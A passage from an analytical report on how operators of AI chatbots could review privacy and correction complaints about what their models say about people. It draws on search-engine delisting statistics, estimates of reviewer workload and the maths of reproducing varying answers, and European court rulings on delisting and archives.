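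Microsoft's search engine, Bing, received about 18,700 requests in the year to June 2026, roughly a tenth of Google's latest annual figure. Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests* lists 9,453 requests covering 46,510 URLs for the first half of 2026, and 113,763 requests covering 374,766 URLs since May 2014. These figures include a small number from Russia, which has a similar law. The cumulative URL figure needs some caution, because the previous edition gave a higher one, 434,592, and the newer edition doesn't explain the drop.

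### Who sends the requests

Google has sorted requesters into categories since January 2016. Private individuals sent 90.7% of the requests, minors 3.9%, politicians and government officials 1.8%, and companies 1.8%. Bertram and colleagues counted URLs instead, up to May 2019, and found that private individuals accounted for 84.3%, minors for 5.6%, public figures outside government, such as well-known actors, for 4.0%, and officials for 3.5%.

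Google uses "private individual" as the default label for anyone who doesn't fit a special category. The label covers a surgeon with unhappy patients and a man with a recent fraud conviction, as well as people whom the public has no reason to look up. Nine out of ten requesters are private individuals in this sense, but an operator can't assume from this that their requests will all be easy.

Most requesters ask Google to delist only a few URLs. Among the 502,648 requesters in the study, 35.0% named a single URL and 74.7% named five or fewer. The 1,000 most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, sent 16.3% of all URLs. Many of them were law firms and reputation management services acting for paying clients. The most active requester named 8,222 URLs. On its current page, Google attributes about 20% of URLs, or 1.4 million, to the top 1% of requesters. It dates this figure to January 2018,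 but 1.4 million is a fifth of the 2025 total, so the date has probably not been updated.

These professional requesters obtained 23.4% of all delistings, which is more than their share of URLs. They may choose better cases or know how to present them. An operator probably needs a separate process for their requests, so that a law firm's list of 500 URLs does not delay a parent's request to delist one page about their child.

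The operator also has to plan for different languages. France, Germany and the United Kingdom together accounted for half of the URLs in the study, but French users asked to delist about 12 URLs per thousand internet users, compared with about 7 in Germany and the United Kingdom. The type of page also varied by country. News sites made up 33.0% of the URLs from Italy and 10.5% of those from Germany, where newspapers tend not to name people in crime stories. A reviewer will need more time to read an Italian court report and find out how the case ended than to check a French directory page with a phone number on it.

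### How many reviewers the work takes

Google took a median of 85 days to decide requests that arrived in the first two months. Bertram and colleagues attribute the delay to reviewers still having to establish what counted as inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, though the volume of requests probably contributed. After January 2017, the median was six days per URL. The GDPR now gives a controller one month to respond, which it can extend by two more if requests are complex or numerous. Google would have missed the one-month deadline for at least half of the early requests, and probably the extended deadline for many of them. A chatbot operator can borrow many of the criteria that search companies have developed, but few cases about fabricated claims have been decided, so its reviewers may also be slow at first.

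At least one person reviewed every request in the study, and no software took part in the decisions. Google does not seem to publish how many people do this work, and the only measure of it in the study is "thousands of hours" of review. As a rough estimate, if a reviewer needs ten minutes per URL (about 46 minutes for an average request), the 816,000 URLs from the latest year would take 136,000 hours. At 1,700 working hours a year, Google would need 80 full-time reviewers, plus managers, lawyers and people to handle appeals.

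Each minute added to or cut from the time spent per URL changes the number of reviewers needed by eight, so five minutes would require 40 reviewers and twenty minutes 160. The mix of cases matters as much as the average. If nine out of ten URLs took five minutes and the tenth took an hour, the operator would need 84 reviewers, almost the same number as before, but they would spend more than half their time on the difficult tenth. Clear guidance on old convictions and professional misconduct could then save more work than a better form.

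Volumes also vary from week to week. In the year to February 2025, Google received an average of 15,700 URLs a week, with a high of 23,100 and a low of 9,500 just before Christmas. A team of 80 would have finished the busiest week with around 7,400 URLs left over, about half a week's work, which temporary staff or overtime could cover. An opening surge of three times the normal volume for two months is much harder to absorb.

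Software can reduce reviewers' workload without deciding requests. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) describes automated systems that now send removal requests to staff with the right language and expertise. The systems also identify URLs that are not in Google's index and so need no removal. If automation cut the review time for a quarter of the URLs from ten minutes to one, 62 reviewers would be enough.

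Google has automated much more of its handling of complaints about Google Maps, where businesses and others object to reviews. In the first half of 2025 it received 930,825 defamation notices about Maps in the EU, more than five times the number of delisting requests it receives from all of Europe in a year. It processed about two thirds of all Maps notices without human involvement, and the median time to act was less than a day. Google took 919,363 actions on Maps because it considered the content illegal. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures don't give an exact success rate, but most complaints appear to have succeeded.

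Google adds that appeals changed only 0.26% of its fully automated decisions to remove allegedly defamatory local reviews. This is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because someone who wrote a two-line review may not bother to appeal. A chatbot operator with too few staff to assess complaints could easily end up equally unsure whether its decisions were right. Granting every complaint is the easiest way to handle a large number of them, and users would not know which answers had been removed.

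### What changes when the complaint is about a model

Google's delisting form asks for the URLs, the searches that lead to them, and a short explanation of how each page relates to the requester, so the operator knows roughly how much work a request involves when it arrives. The bicycle shop owner can't provide such a list because she has seen only one answer, on a customer's phone. The chatbot may have made the same false claim about a conviction to hundreds of other people in different words, or it may never have repeated it.

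She also found out by accident. Anyone can search for their own name and see roughly what an employer or neighbour would see, but a chatbot's answers appear in private conversations, so many people will never learn what a model says about them. This makes the number of complaints a poor measure of how many false claims a model produces. A newspaper story about one bad answer could also prompt thousands of people to check their own names in the same week.

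An operator still needs a unit to count, and the most practical one is probably a single claim about one person. The shop owner's complaint would then contain three claims: the bankruptcy, the address and the conviction. Fifty differently worded answers that mention the conviction would still count as one. The choice of unit matters because a reputation service could use a script to ask a chatbot thousands of questions about a client and submit every unfavourable answer. In search, it can complain only about pages that already exist.

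Before deciding on a claim, someone has to find out whether the system still produces it. Suppose a reviewer asks the chatbot twenty questions about the shop owner, five times each, with web search switched on and then off. At half a minute per answer, reading the 200 answers takes 100 minutes. That is about twice the estimate for a whole delisting request, and it doesn't include checking whether the conviction is real. If a second model read the answers and passed on only the twenty most relevant, the reviewer's reading would take ten minutes. This step suits automation because it only involves looking for a particular claim, not weighing one person's rights against another's.

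Estimating the number of complaints is harder, but Bing offers one possible comparison. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* puts Bing's monthly EU users at about 172 million in the first half of 2026. People in EU countries sent Bing about 11,400 delisting requests in the year to June. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature at about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. At Bing's rate of requests per user, OpenAI would receive around 12,000 requests a year from the EU. Reading all the answers by hand, at 100 minutes per request, would take 12 reviewers. If OpenAI received as many requests as Google, it would need about 175 reviewers.

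The true number could easily be several times higher or lower than 12,000. Bing's rate may be low because people who worry about search results go to Google first. ChatGPT also has users who never switch on search, and it can generate false accusations, which a list of links rarely does. But most people don't know they have anything to complain about, which would reduce the number of requests.

Some complaints will still be about a specific URL. If the chatbot takes home addresses from a site like mrkoll.se, each affected person could ask the operator to exclude their own page, and the operator would face the same stream of requests that Google does. The operator could avoid most of these requests by not using such sites for questions about people who have no public role. A search company has less freedom to do this, because users expect it to find existing pages.

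### What the companies publish about complaints

People can complain to OpenAI in several ways. OpenAI asks people to identify themselves on its form for removing personal data and, as The Decoder reported when the form was new, warns them that it will weigh their privacy against the public's access to information and may refuse. A separate form covers illegal content, and users can also report an answer inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that it can block a reported search result from ChatGPT Search, which is the closest equivalent to a delisting. The shop owner might reasonably use the first form for her address and the second for the conviction, in which case two departments could each count part of her case.

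The largest published numbers come from OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which covers users worldwide in 2024. OpenAI received 1,633,986 requests for access to data, 751,976 for deletion and 76,626 for correction. OpenAI does not separate requests about what a model says from requests about a user's own account, but most were almost certainly about accounts. It completed 98.6% of the correction requests at least in part and took less than 72 hours on average. Its example of a reason for refusing a request is failure to verify an account. Given its reply in the date-of-birth case, OpenAI was very unlikely to be correcting tens of thousands of facts in its model.

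Similar reports from other companies are no more helpful. Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* lists 27 deletion requests and no correction requests from Californians who contacted the company in 2024. It has no figures specific to Google's AI products. xAI counted 65 deletion requests and no correction requests from Californians in 2025, but people may have complained about Grok's answers through other channels.

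The EU's Digital Services Act could in principle produce better figures. Its standard reporting template has categories for the right to be forgotten and for defamation, as the copy in Mercedes-Benz's *Transparency reports MBI 2026* (2026) shows. OpenAI uses this template for its notice counts, so its 2025 data may contain the nearest thing to a public count. But according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sorts notices by what the reporter alleged, and the data also cover a developer forum and customised versions of ChatGPT that users have built. A defamation notice could concern a forum post, and requests sent through the privacy form might not appear at all.

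Microsoft gives a legal reason for not counting complaints about the output of Bing's AI features. The Act defines content moderation in terms of content that users provide, and Microsoft argues that this output does not come from users. Its report for the first half of 2026 covers Copilot Search, which answers questions with generated text, but does not include the number of people who complained about how its answers described them. Microsoft does count appeals about its image and video generators, and there were 1,817 such appeals.

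Anthropic does not seem to publish a count either. Its privacy policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, says that people's rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to act on. It is unclear whether Meta publishes any figures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has numbers for government requests and child safety reports, but no heading for people who object to ChatGPT's output about them.

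This may improve slightly next year. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules for such services. Google is already subject to those rules and publishes its report twice a year. But the required categories reveal little. Google's report counts 224,939 URLs removed from Search for data protection and privacy reasons in the first half of 2025, but has no separate line for complaints about AI Overviews.

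## Checking who is asking and whether the claim is false

Before weighing privacy against the public's interest, a reviewer needs to know who is asking, whether the page or answer is about the requester, exactly what the operator should look at, and whether the evidence supports the request. In search, about a quarter of requests fail at this stage because the requester made a mistake.

### Identity, name and web address

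Bertram and colleagues explain that Google requires a document confirming the requester's identity, which need not be a government ID. Without this check, a builder's competitor could pose as the builder and ask Google to delist pages that praise his work. Reviewers also need to know whether the requester is a minor, a politician or another public figure, because this affects how they later weigh the request. The requester must have a connection to the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland.

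The reviewer then checks that the page is about the requester. Some pages don't mention the name, and others concern a namesake. Delisting a namesake's page can do damage because a delisting applies to the name. If a man called Jan Novák gets Google to delist an article about another Jan Novák's fraud conviction, people who search for the convicted man by name won't find it.

An identity document proves less when the complaint is about a chatbot. It confirms the bicycle shop owner's name, but an answer saying that a woman of that name committed fraud may be true of somebody else. If the answer also mentions her shop, it is clearly about her, just as the false murder story was clearly about Holmen because it included his home town. An operator therefore has to ask for a few distinguishing details, such as a town and an occupation.

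Of the requests filed since Google began categorising them in 2016, 25.8% failed because the requester gave incomplete or inaccurate information. Some people named pages that weren't in Google's index, or entered "facebook.com" when they meant a particular profile. Others sent shortened links, including 6,236 from Google's own link-shortening service. Google's index doesn't contain these links, and Google delisted 0.6% of them. A form that checks each address as the person types it could prevent many of these failures.

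A complete request about a chatbot's answer would include the exact question, the full text of the answer, the date, the product, and whether web search was on. The shop owner has almost none of this, so an operator that rejected incomplete complaints as strictly as a search company does would reject hers, although she has made no mistake. Her name, her town and the false claim are enough for a reviewer to start investigating.

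### Reproducing an answer that varies

The obvious next step is to ask the chatbot the customer's question again. Because the answers vary, asking once is not enough.

If the false claim appears in a share p of all answers to a question, the chance that n independent answers all omit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the claim appears in 5% of answers, a reviewer who runs the question 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it. The reviewer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

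| Share of answers with the claim | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

If n runs all give clean answers, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. This bound comes from setting the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and solving for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty clean answers rule out only rates above about 15%, while 300 rule out rates above 1%.

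Even a rate of 1% can matter to a private individual. If fifty people ask about the shop owner in a year, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them, possibly her landlord, reads about the conviction.

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, so each one needs a new chat with any memory of earlier conversations switched off. It also assumes that the reviewer asks what real users ask. If the reviewer asks twenty different questions five times each and none of the 100 answers contains the claim, its average rate across those questions is probably below about 3%. But if just one of the questions produces the claim in a fifth of its answers, five runs of that question will miss it 33% of the time. It makes sense to run the reported question at least 59 times and to spread the remaining runs over other wordings, including suspicious questions such as "Has she ever been in trouble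 with the law?", since a wary customer might well ask that.

Besides repeating the question, the operator can check the probability the model assigns to each possible continuation, and it may have kept the older version that gave the answer. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes a tool that approximates this from outside. It gives the model a sentence about a person with the last word cut to its first two letters, and asks it to complete the word. It repeats this with up to five wordings and with random pairs of letters, then combines how often each value appears with the probability the model assigns to it. An operator could run a similar test on a sentence about the shop owner's supposed crime and repeat it with an invented name. If "fraud" is just as probable for the invented name, the model probably hasn't learned anything about her and is guessing.

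The operator may also have a log of the original conversation and could use it to check whether the customer's screenshot is genuine. But the conversation belongs to the customer, and searching every user's chats for the shop owner's name would invade many people's privacy to protect hers. The operator could instead ask the customer to share the chat.

If 300 runs do not reproduce the claim, the complaint may still be accurate, because the model may have changed since the customer used it or may produce the claim very rarely. The reviewer can still check whether the claim is false. If it is, the operator has little reason to wait for another customer to see it before acting.

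### What the requester has to prove about a web page

Search companies have good reason to check what requesters tell them. Bertram and colleagues describe someone convicted of domestic violence twice in the previous five years who asked Google to delist pages because the first conviction was "spent", meaning that enough time had passed for the law to treat it as over. The requester attributed all the pages to the first conviction and didn't mention that the second was not spent. The reviewers noticed and rejected the request.

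A businessman convicted of benefit fraud got further by sending Google documents that appeared to show a court had acquitted him. Google delisted 150 URLs. He later asked it to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers rechecked the documents he had sent, found that they were forged, and restored all 150 URLs. They caught him only because he made a second request, so other forgeries may well have succeeded.

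In December 2022, the European Court of Justice decided in *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20) how much a requester has to prove. TU headed a group of investment companies. RE, TU's partner, had held a senior position in one of them. In 2015 a website run by a New York company published three articles criticising the group's investment model. One included photos of TU in a luxury car and a helicopter. TU and RE said the articles contained false claims and that the website blackmailed companies by publishing negative reports and offering to delete them for money. Google refused to delist the articles because it didn't know whether they were accurate.

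Two courts in Cologne sided with Google. Germany's Federal Court of Justice thought neither side should bear the whole burden of proof. It suggested requesters should normally seek at least an interim order against the publisher first, if they could identify and reach it. The European Court of Justice rejected this as an unreasonable burden. The judgment, reproduced by Ulgen (2023) in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, requires the requester to show that the information, or at least a part that is not minor in relation to the whole, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence that someone in their situation could reasonably be expected to find. This applies to factual claims, since nobody can prove or disprove a value judgement.

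The search company has to consider everything in the request, but it doesn't have to investigate the facts or ask the publisher for its side. The Court feared that search companies would otherwise delist pages almost automatically to avoid the work, and that the public would lose access to accurate reporting. If the evidence is sufficient, the company must delist the page, because freedom of information doesn't include a right to spread or receive false information of this kind. The company must also delist the page if a court decision against the publisher finds that a significant part of the content appears to be false.

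If the evidence is insufficient, the company can leave the link in place, and the requester can go to a data protection authority or a court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), adds that a search company must warn users about such proceedings once it learns of them. So a person who can't yet prove their case can at least get a notice that the claim is in dispute.

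TU and RE could not prove their claim of falsity, and in May 2023 the Federal Court of Justice let Google keep the links to the articles (Etteldorf, 2023, *Federal Court of Justice rules on de-referencing of search listings and thumbnails*). Two months earlier, a Munich court had dismissed another delisting claim, holding that a search company does not have to act merely because someone asserts that an article is untrue (Gesetze Bayern, 2023).

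Ulgen criticises the European Court for setting a high standard without explaining what evidence would meet it, which leaves much to the search companies' discretion. The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had wanted search companies to contact the publisher where possible. Ulgen also points out that the judges did not consider Article 18 of the GDPR, which lets a person demand that a controller restrict its use of disputed data while checking its accuracy.

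### Claims that have no source

This standard, applied literally, could leave the shop owner without a remedy. She can say that no court ever convicted her of fraud, but a bare denial wasn't enough in Munich. In many European countries she could get a certificate from the criminal records office, but it may leave out older convictions and ones from abroad, so it wouldn't prove that she was never convicted. She would also have to send a sensitive document to the company whose chatbot had produced the accusation. If the chatbot had instead invented an affair with a supplier, no office could certify that it never happened.

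The Court's reasons for being lenient with search companies mostly don't apply here. It thought that establishing the truth of an article would go beyond a search company's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", since somebody else wrote it. A chatbot's operator has no publisher to ask, but it has evidence the shop owner can't get. It can rerun the question, inspect the pages the system retrieved, and check its logs. The Court also wanted to keep accurate articles easy to find, and blocking a sentence that has no source doesn't hide an article.

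The GDPR gives some support for moving the burden, because a controller must be able to show that it complies with the accuracy principle. An operator that can't find any basis for an accusation will struggle to do that.

In *TU and RE*, the Federal Court let the article links stay but required Google to remove the thumbnails, the small preview images in its image search. Etteldorf explains that the court treated each thumbnail as a separate publication by Google and judged it without the article around it. Since nothing in the search results justified showing the pictures, TU and RE did not have to prove that the articles were false. A claim fabricated by an AI model is even more clearly the operator's own, because no other website contains it. In the Munich case about the publishing house, Google had to prove that the seriously damaging claims were true, though under personality rights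 law and not the GDPR.

No European court seems to have settled who has to prove what when a model fabricates a claim about a private individual. The best rule is probably to ask the requester for a specific denial and any easily obtained evidence, and then to require the operator to find a source. As Article 18 suggests, the operator can stop the chatbot from mentioning the conviction for the few days the check takes, with little harm to anyone.

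### How often models get named people wrong

A reviewer weighing a person's denial against a model's unsourced statement needs to know roughly how reliable such statements are. The most precise figures are for fairly well-known people. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from FActScore, a test in which models write biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles. Without web access, OpenAI found that 3.7% of the claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were false, compared with 24.2% for o3, an older reasoning model. With web access, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%.

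These rates are per claim, and a biography contains many claims. If a biography has thirty claims and errors occur independently, a 3.7% error rate means a 68% chance of at least one false claim, and a 1.0% rate still means a 26% chance. Questions about people may also be harder than average. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, a Nature report reprinted by Human Progress, gives offline error rates of only 1.4% for GPT-5 and 7.9% for o3 in a broader test with questions about people or places. OpenAI has since released better models, so current rates are probably lower, at least for people with Wikipedia articles.

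Models are much less accurate about private individuals. Staufer and Morehouse tested what GPT-4o associated with the names of 303 EU residents, using 50 features that ranged from eye colour to medical conditions. The model reached 60% accuracy on only 11 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, some of which it could often predict from the name. The test required the model to complete a sentence, so it couldn't easily decline to answer. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation would probably make fewer false statements, but the results show how little reliable information the model had about these people.

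Staufer and Morehouse also found that models can be consistently wrong. When asked which hand a famous person used, many models kept answering "ambidextrous". So a reviewer who reruns the question about the shop owner 59 times and sees the fraud conviction in 50 answers has confirmed that the chatbot makes the claim, but learned almost nothing about whether it is true.

Web search makes a model's output about a person much more accurate. In *Profiling for Pennies*, people checked whether each fact a system produced about the 30 researchers was true and explicitly linked to the right person. Without search, none of GPT-4o's facts passed. With search, 71% did, and with search and step-by-step reasoning, 92% did. The agent IcebergExplorer also reached 92% with GPT-4o, and found about 70 facts per person. With GPT-4.1, it found about 100, but only 79% passed, so roughly 21 facts per researcher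 failed. Accuracy might be lower for someone with a thinner public record, such as a shopkeeper.

Accurate answers can harm people too. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test in which Futurism journalists asked Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them. Complaints about addresses need careful handling, because a person who asks an operator to remove an address may have to confirm that it is right. The reviewer doesn't need that confirmation, since a plausible home address is reason enough to act if the person has no public role.

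Nobody seems to have measured how often models confuse namesakes. The nearest figure is that about 23% of the photos IcebergExplorer collected were not authentic or not correctly matched to the researcher, but this mixes different kinds of error. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme searched noyb's complaints and three databases of AI incidents, and found very few documented cases of models making false statements about people. They think many more go unreported. They classify the errors into eight types, including invented facts, outdated information and confused identities. In one example of confused identities, a model merged two US senators named Grundy into one who served two terms a century apart.

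Another of their types, a wrong role in a real event, is especially hard for a reviewer to judge. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a child abuser and a con man who defrauded widows. The crimes were real, but he had only written about them. A reviewer who searched for his name together with the crimes would have found plenty of pages containing both, and might have concluded that they supported the answer. To catch this kind of error, a reviewer has to read the pages closely enough to see who committed the crimes and who reported on them.

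### When the denial is false

Some requesters will deny things that are true. The businessman with the forged acquittal papers would have told a chatbot operator that it had invented his conviction. If an operator believes every denial, people with something to hide can easily get true but damaging information removed, which is what the European Court wanted to prevent in search.

The reviewer can catch many of these people by looking for a source. If the reviewer finds a newspaper report of the businessman's conviction, the claim isn't fabricated. The businessman then has to show that the report is manifestly inaccurate, as he would in a search delisting request, or argue that it is too old or too private to appear. For a serious accusation, the reviewer should look beyond the first page of results and search in the local language, since a short report in a regional newspaper may be the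 only record.

The difficult cases are true accusations that no accessible page supports. The only report may have appeared on paper, or the publisher may have taken it down after the model was trained on it. An operator that blocks such a claim hides something true. But a user who read the claim could not check it either, and would have to trust a system that is often wrong about private individuals. If a source turns up later, the operator can reverse its decision, as Google did with the 150 URLs.

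For the shop owner, the search may well explain the error. Suppose the reviewer finds a court report about a woman with the same name who defrauded customers in another city. The report mentions a car dealership, and the woman is twenty years older than the shop owner. This settles the question better than any document the shop owner could have sent. It also shows why the operator shouldn't simply block the name together with the word "fraud", because the other woman's customers may have good reason to ask about her.

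## Weighing privacy against the public interest: the legal criteria

If a reviewer finds a real source for a claim, the operator still has to decide whether the public's interest in the information outweighs the person's interest in keeping it out of view. The judges in Google Spain mentioned the sensitivity of the information, its age and the person's role in public life, but gave little other guidance. Regulators and an advisory council set up by Google then published more detailed criteria, which courts have since had to apply to individual cases.

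### The regulators' criteria

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (November 2014) set out thirteen criteria for national authorities handling complaints from people whose delisting requests a search company had refused. The Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, stressed that no single criterion decides a case.

One criterion is whether the person has a role in public life. In the Working Party's view, someone can have such a role without being famous, and politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually do. As a rule of thumb, an authority should consider whether finding the information through a name search would protect people against improper public or professional conduct. By that standard, patients have a claim to know about a surgeon's disciplinary record but not about the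 surgeon's divorce. Authorities are also more likely to require a delisting if the person was under 18 when the page appeared.

Other criteria concern the information itself. Authorities look at whether it is accurate and up to date, whether it relates to the person's work, and whether the person still does that work. Something published fifteen years ago may be less relevant than something published last year. Information about health, sexuality or religion weighs in favour of delisting, as does a real risk of stalking or identity theft. Requesters don't have to prove harm, but evidence of it counts strongly in their favour. Authorities are more willing to delist results about minor offences from long ago than results about serious recent ones.

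The last group of criteria concerns how the information came to be published. An authority considers whether the requester made it public, whether a journalist wrote about it, and whether a law required its publication. None of these automatically entitles a search company to refuse. Costeja won his case even though Spanish law required the notices about his debts.

Google's advisory council reported in February 2015 after seven consultations across Europe, according to council member Luciano Floridi. SC Magazine's *Google advisory committee releases right to be forgotten report* lists its four criteria: the person's role in public life, the nature of the information, its source, and time. The report has no legal standing, as SCL's *Google Advisory Council Reports on RtbF* (2015) points out, and the council was divided. *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on „Right to be Forgotten“*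 (Härting, 2015) names eight members, five of whom added a dissent or comment of their own. But the council gave the source more prominence than the Working Party had, which helps a reviewer compare a national newspaper with an anonymous blog.

The EDPB kept the Working Party's criteria in its 2020 guidelines but adapted them to the GDPR's right to object. A search company that has no compelling reason to keep a link must delist the page without applying the criteria. A person might object because a search result hurts their job applications, and being a child is also a sufficient reason. The Board also considers how long the information was supposed to remain public. If a law requires a notice to stay online for five years and it is still there after ten, the person has a strong case for delisting.

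### Sensitive data and criminal proceedings

These lists leave open how much each criterion should count. For sensitive data, the European Court of Justice, or CJEU, gave a partial answer. In the CJEU's *GC and Others v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), four people in France challenged Google's refusals to delist pages about them:

- A woman had been head of cabinet to a mayor. A satirical video posted in 2011, while she was running for local office, claimed that the two had an intimate relationship. By the time Google refused her request, she had left the job and was not a candidate.
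- A former public relations officer of the Church of Scientology appeared in a 2008 newspaper article about a member's suicide.
- A man had faced questioning in an investigation into a political party's funding that began in 1995. The proceedings against him ended in 2010 without a trial, but most of the articles dated from the start and didn't mention the outcome.
- A man had received a seven-year prison sentence for sexually assaulting children. Two newspapers had reported on the hearing, and one included intimate details about him.

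EU law generally prohibits companies from processing data about matters such as health, sex life, religion and political opinions, and it restricts the use of data about crimes. The Court held that these rules apply to search companies, but only once somebody requests delisting. Otherwise, the companies would have to check the entire web in advance. After a request, the company must delist the page unless the link is "strictly necessary" to protect the freedom of information of people who search for the name. For ordinary data, the link only has to be "necessary".

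A search company may refuse a delisting request if the person clearly made the sensitive data public themselves, although that person can still object because of their particular situation. The company can't rely on consent, because someone who asks for a delisting has evidently withdrawn it.

For reports on earlier stages of criminal proceedings, the Court said a company must consider the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed, the person's public role and past conduct, the public's current interest, the content and form of the publication, and its consequences for the person. Information about an investigation counts as criminal data even if the investigation never led to a conviction.

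The Court also requires that, when the links stay, the company arrange the results to give an accurate picture of the current legal position, with pages about it at the top. Someone searching for the man in the party funding case would first see that the case against him had ended, and then that investigators had questioned him. A chatbot's operator can meet this standard more easily, because one sentence can report both the investigation and its outcome. An answer that mentions only the investigation would be worse than a list of links, where a reader might at least notice a later article.

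The judges left the four requests for the French court to decide. Under their test, the woman in the video seems to have had the strongest case, because the claim concerned her sex life and she had left politics. It is easier to argue that parents need to be able to find the conviction for assaulting children, though they hardly need the intimate details.

### Two businessmen with old convictions

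A year earlier, an English judge had heard two similar claims against Google, one after the other, and decided them in opposite ways. Both claimants were businessmen who had gone to prison many years before (Warby, 2018, *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC*). Their convictions had since become "spent", or legally over. The judge kept their names secret so that the case would not publicise what they wanted people to forget.

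The official summary, the High Court's *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), gives the facts on which the decisions turned:

| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
| Plea | Convicted after a trial | Pleaded guilty |
| Sentence | Four years | Six months |
| Attitude since | No remorse; misled the public and the court | Admitted guilt; genuine remorse |
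| Current work | Still in business, with a risk of misleading people again | A different field, with no sign of a risk |
| Complaints of inaccuracy | All six failed | The only one succeeded |
| Result | Links stayed | Google had to delist |

The judge used the Working Party's criteria in both cases. NT1's conviction was older, dating from the late 1990s, while NT2's dated from the following decade. NT1 still lost, mainly because the information could protect people who might do business with him. His crime involved dishonesty in business, he was still in business, and he was still being dishonest about the crime. NT2's crime, by contrast, revealed little about how he would behave in his new field.

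When NT1 was sentenced, a conviction with a four-year term could never become spent. Parliament later raised the limit to exactly four years, so his conviction only just qualified. The judge treated the law on spent convictions as one consideration among several and gave it little weight in his case.

Warby found the matter more finely balanced than did the lawyers on both sides, who had called their cases "overwhelming". He also had far better evidence than a reviewer does, because both men testified and faced cross-examination, which helped him judge whether NT2's remorse was genuine. A reviewer can't test remorse this way from a web form. The plea, the length of the sentence and the person's current business are easier to check, and they would have supported the same results in these two cases. Google had refused NT2's request within nine days because the links concerned his professional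 life, which was true but did not address whether his past still mattered to the work he was doing.

### A newspaper's own archive

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts, has considered a more intrusive step than delisting. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* reported on a car accident that killed two people and injured three, and gave the driver's full name. A court later convicted him, and after serving his sentence he obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online for free, and anyone who searched for his name could find the article.

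The driver, a doctor, asked the newspaper to make him anonymous. Belgian courts ordered it to replace his name with an X in the online version, and the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, complained that this violated press freedom. In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation (*Judgment concerning Belgium*, 2023), by 12 votes to 5 (Tomlinson, *Case Law, Strasbourg, Hurbain v Belgium*, 2023).

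The Court considered the nature of the information, the time that had passed, whether the article was still of interest, how well known the person was and how he had behaved since, the harm to him, how easily people could find the article, and the effect on the press. Almost all of these factors favoured the driver. He had never been a public figure or sought attention, there was no other coverage of the accident, and twenty years later his name added nothing to a debate about road safety. His patients could easily find what the Belgian court had called a "virtual criminal record". The order changed only his name and left the printed newspaper as it was.

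Hurbain argued that delisting would have been less intrusive and that the driver had never asked a search company for it. Sixteen groups, including press freedom organisations, warned that altering archives distorts the historical record, since an unknown person may later become important. Because of this concern, the Court required more from someone who wants an archive changed than from someone who wants a delisting. The person seeking the change must show serious harm to their private life, and courts must choose the effective measure that restricts the press least.

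The lower requirement for delisting makes more sense for a chatbot, because an operator that keeps a sentence out of an answer doesn't alter anybody's archive. The person should therefore not have to prove serious harm. The case also shows that the public can have an interest in an event without having an interest in the names of the people involved.

It also limits what a reviewer can infer from somebody's profession. The Working Party would usually consider a doctor to have a role in public life, but the Belgian court saw no reason to keep naming this one merely because he was a doctor. The two views are compatible if the reviewer asks how the information relates to the person's work. A driving accident has little bearing on somebody's medical practice, whereas an operation performed while drunk would be relevant.

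### Which criteria work for a model's answer

These criteria assume a web page with an author and usually a date. Most of them can be applied to a chatbot's answer, but some depend on knowing where the information came from.

| Criterion | Favours the requester when | Use for a model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public role | They have none, or the information is unrelated to it | Applies |
| Age of the information | It no longer bears on what they do now | Applies, if the reviewer can date it |
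| Sensitivity | It concerns health, sex life, religion or similar matters | Applies |
| Harm | It exposes them to danger or damages their life | Applies |
| Childhood | They were a minor at the time | Applies |
| Standing of the source | The source is weak, or had no special reason to publish | Only with an identifiable source |
| Own publication | They did not make it public, or have withdrawn consent | Only with an identifiable source |
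| Accuracy | It is false | Decides the case if the claim is fabricated |

Harm may weigh more heavily when the request concerns a chatbot's answer than when it concerns a single link. Listing someone's address in a directory is a small intrusion, but including it in a paragraph about their debts helps an angry creditor find them. The reviewer should therefore look at the whole answer, even if the requester complains about only one sentence.

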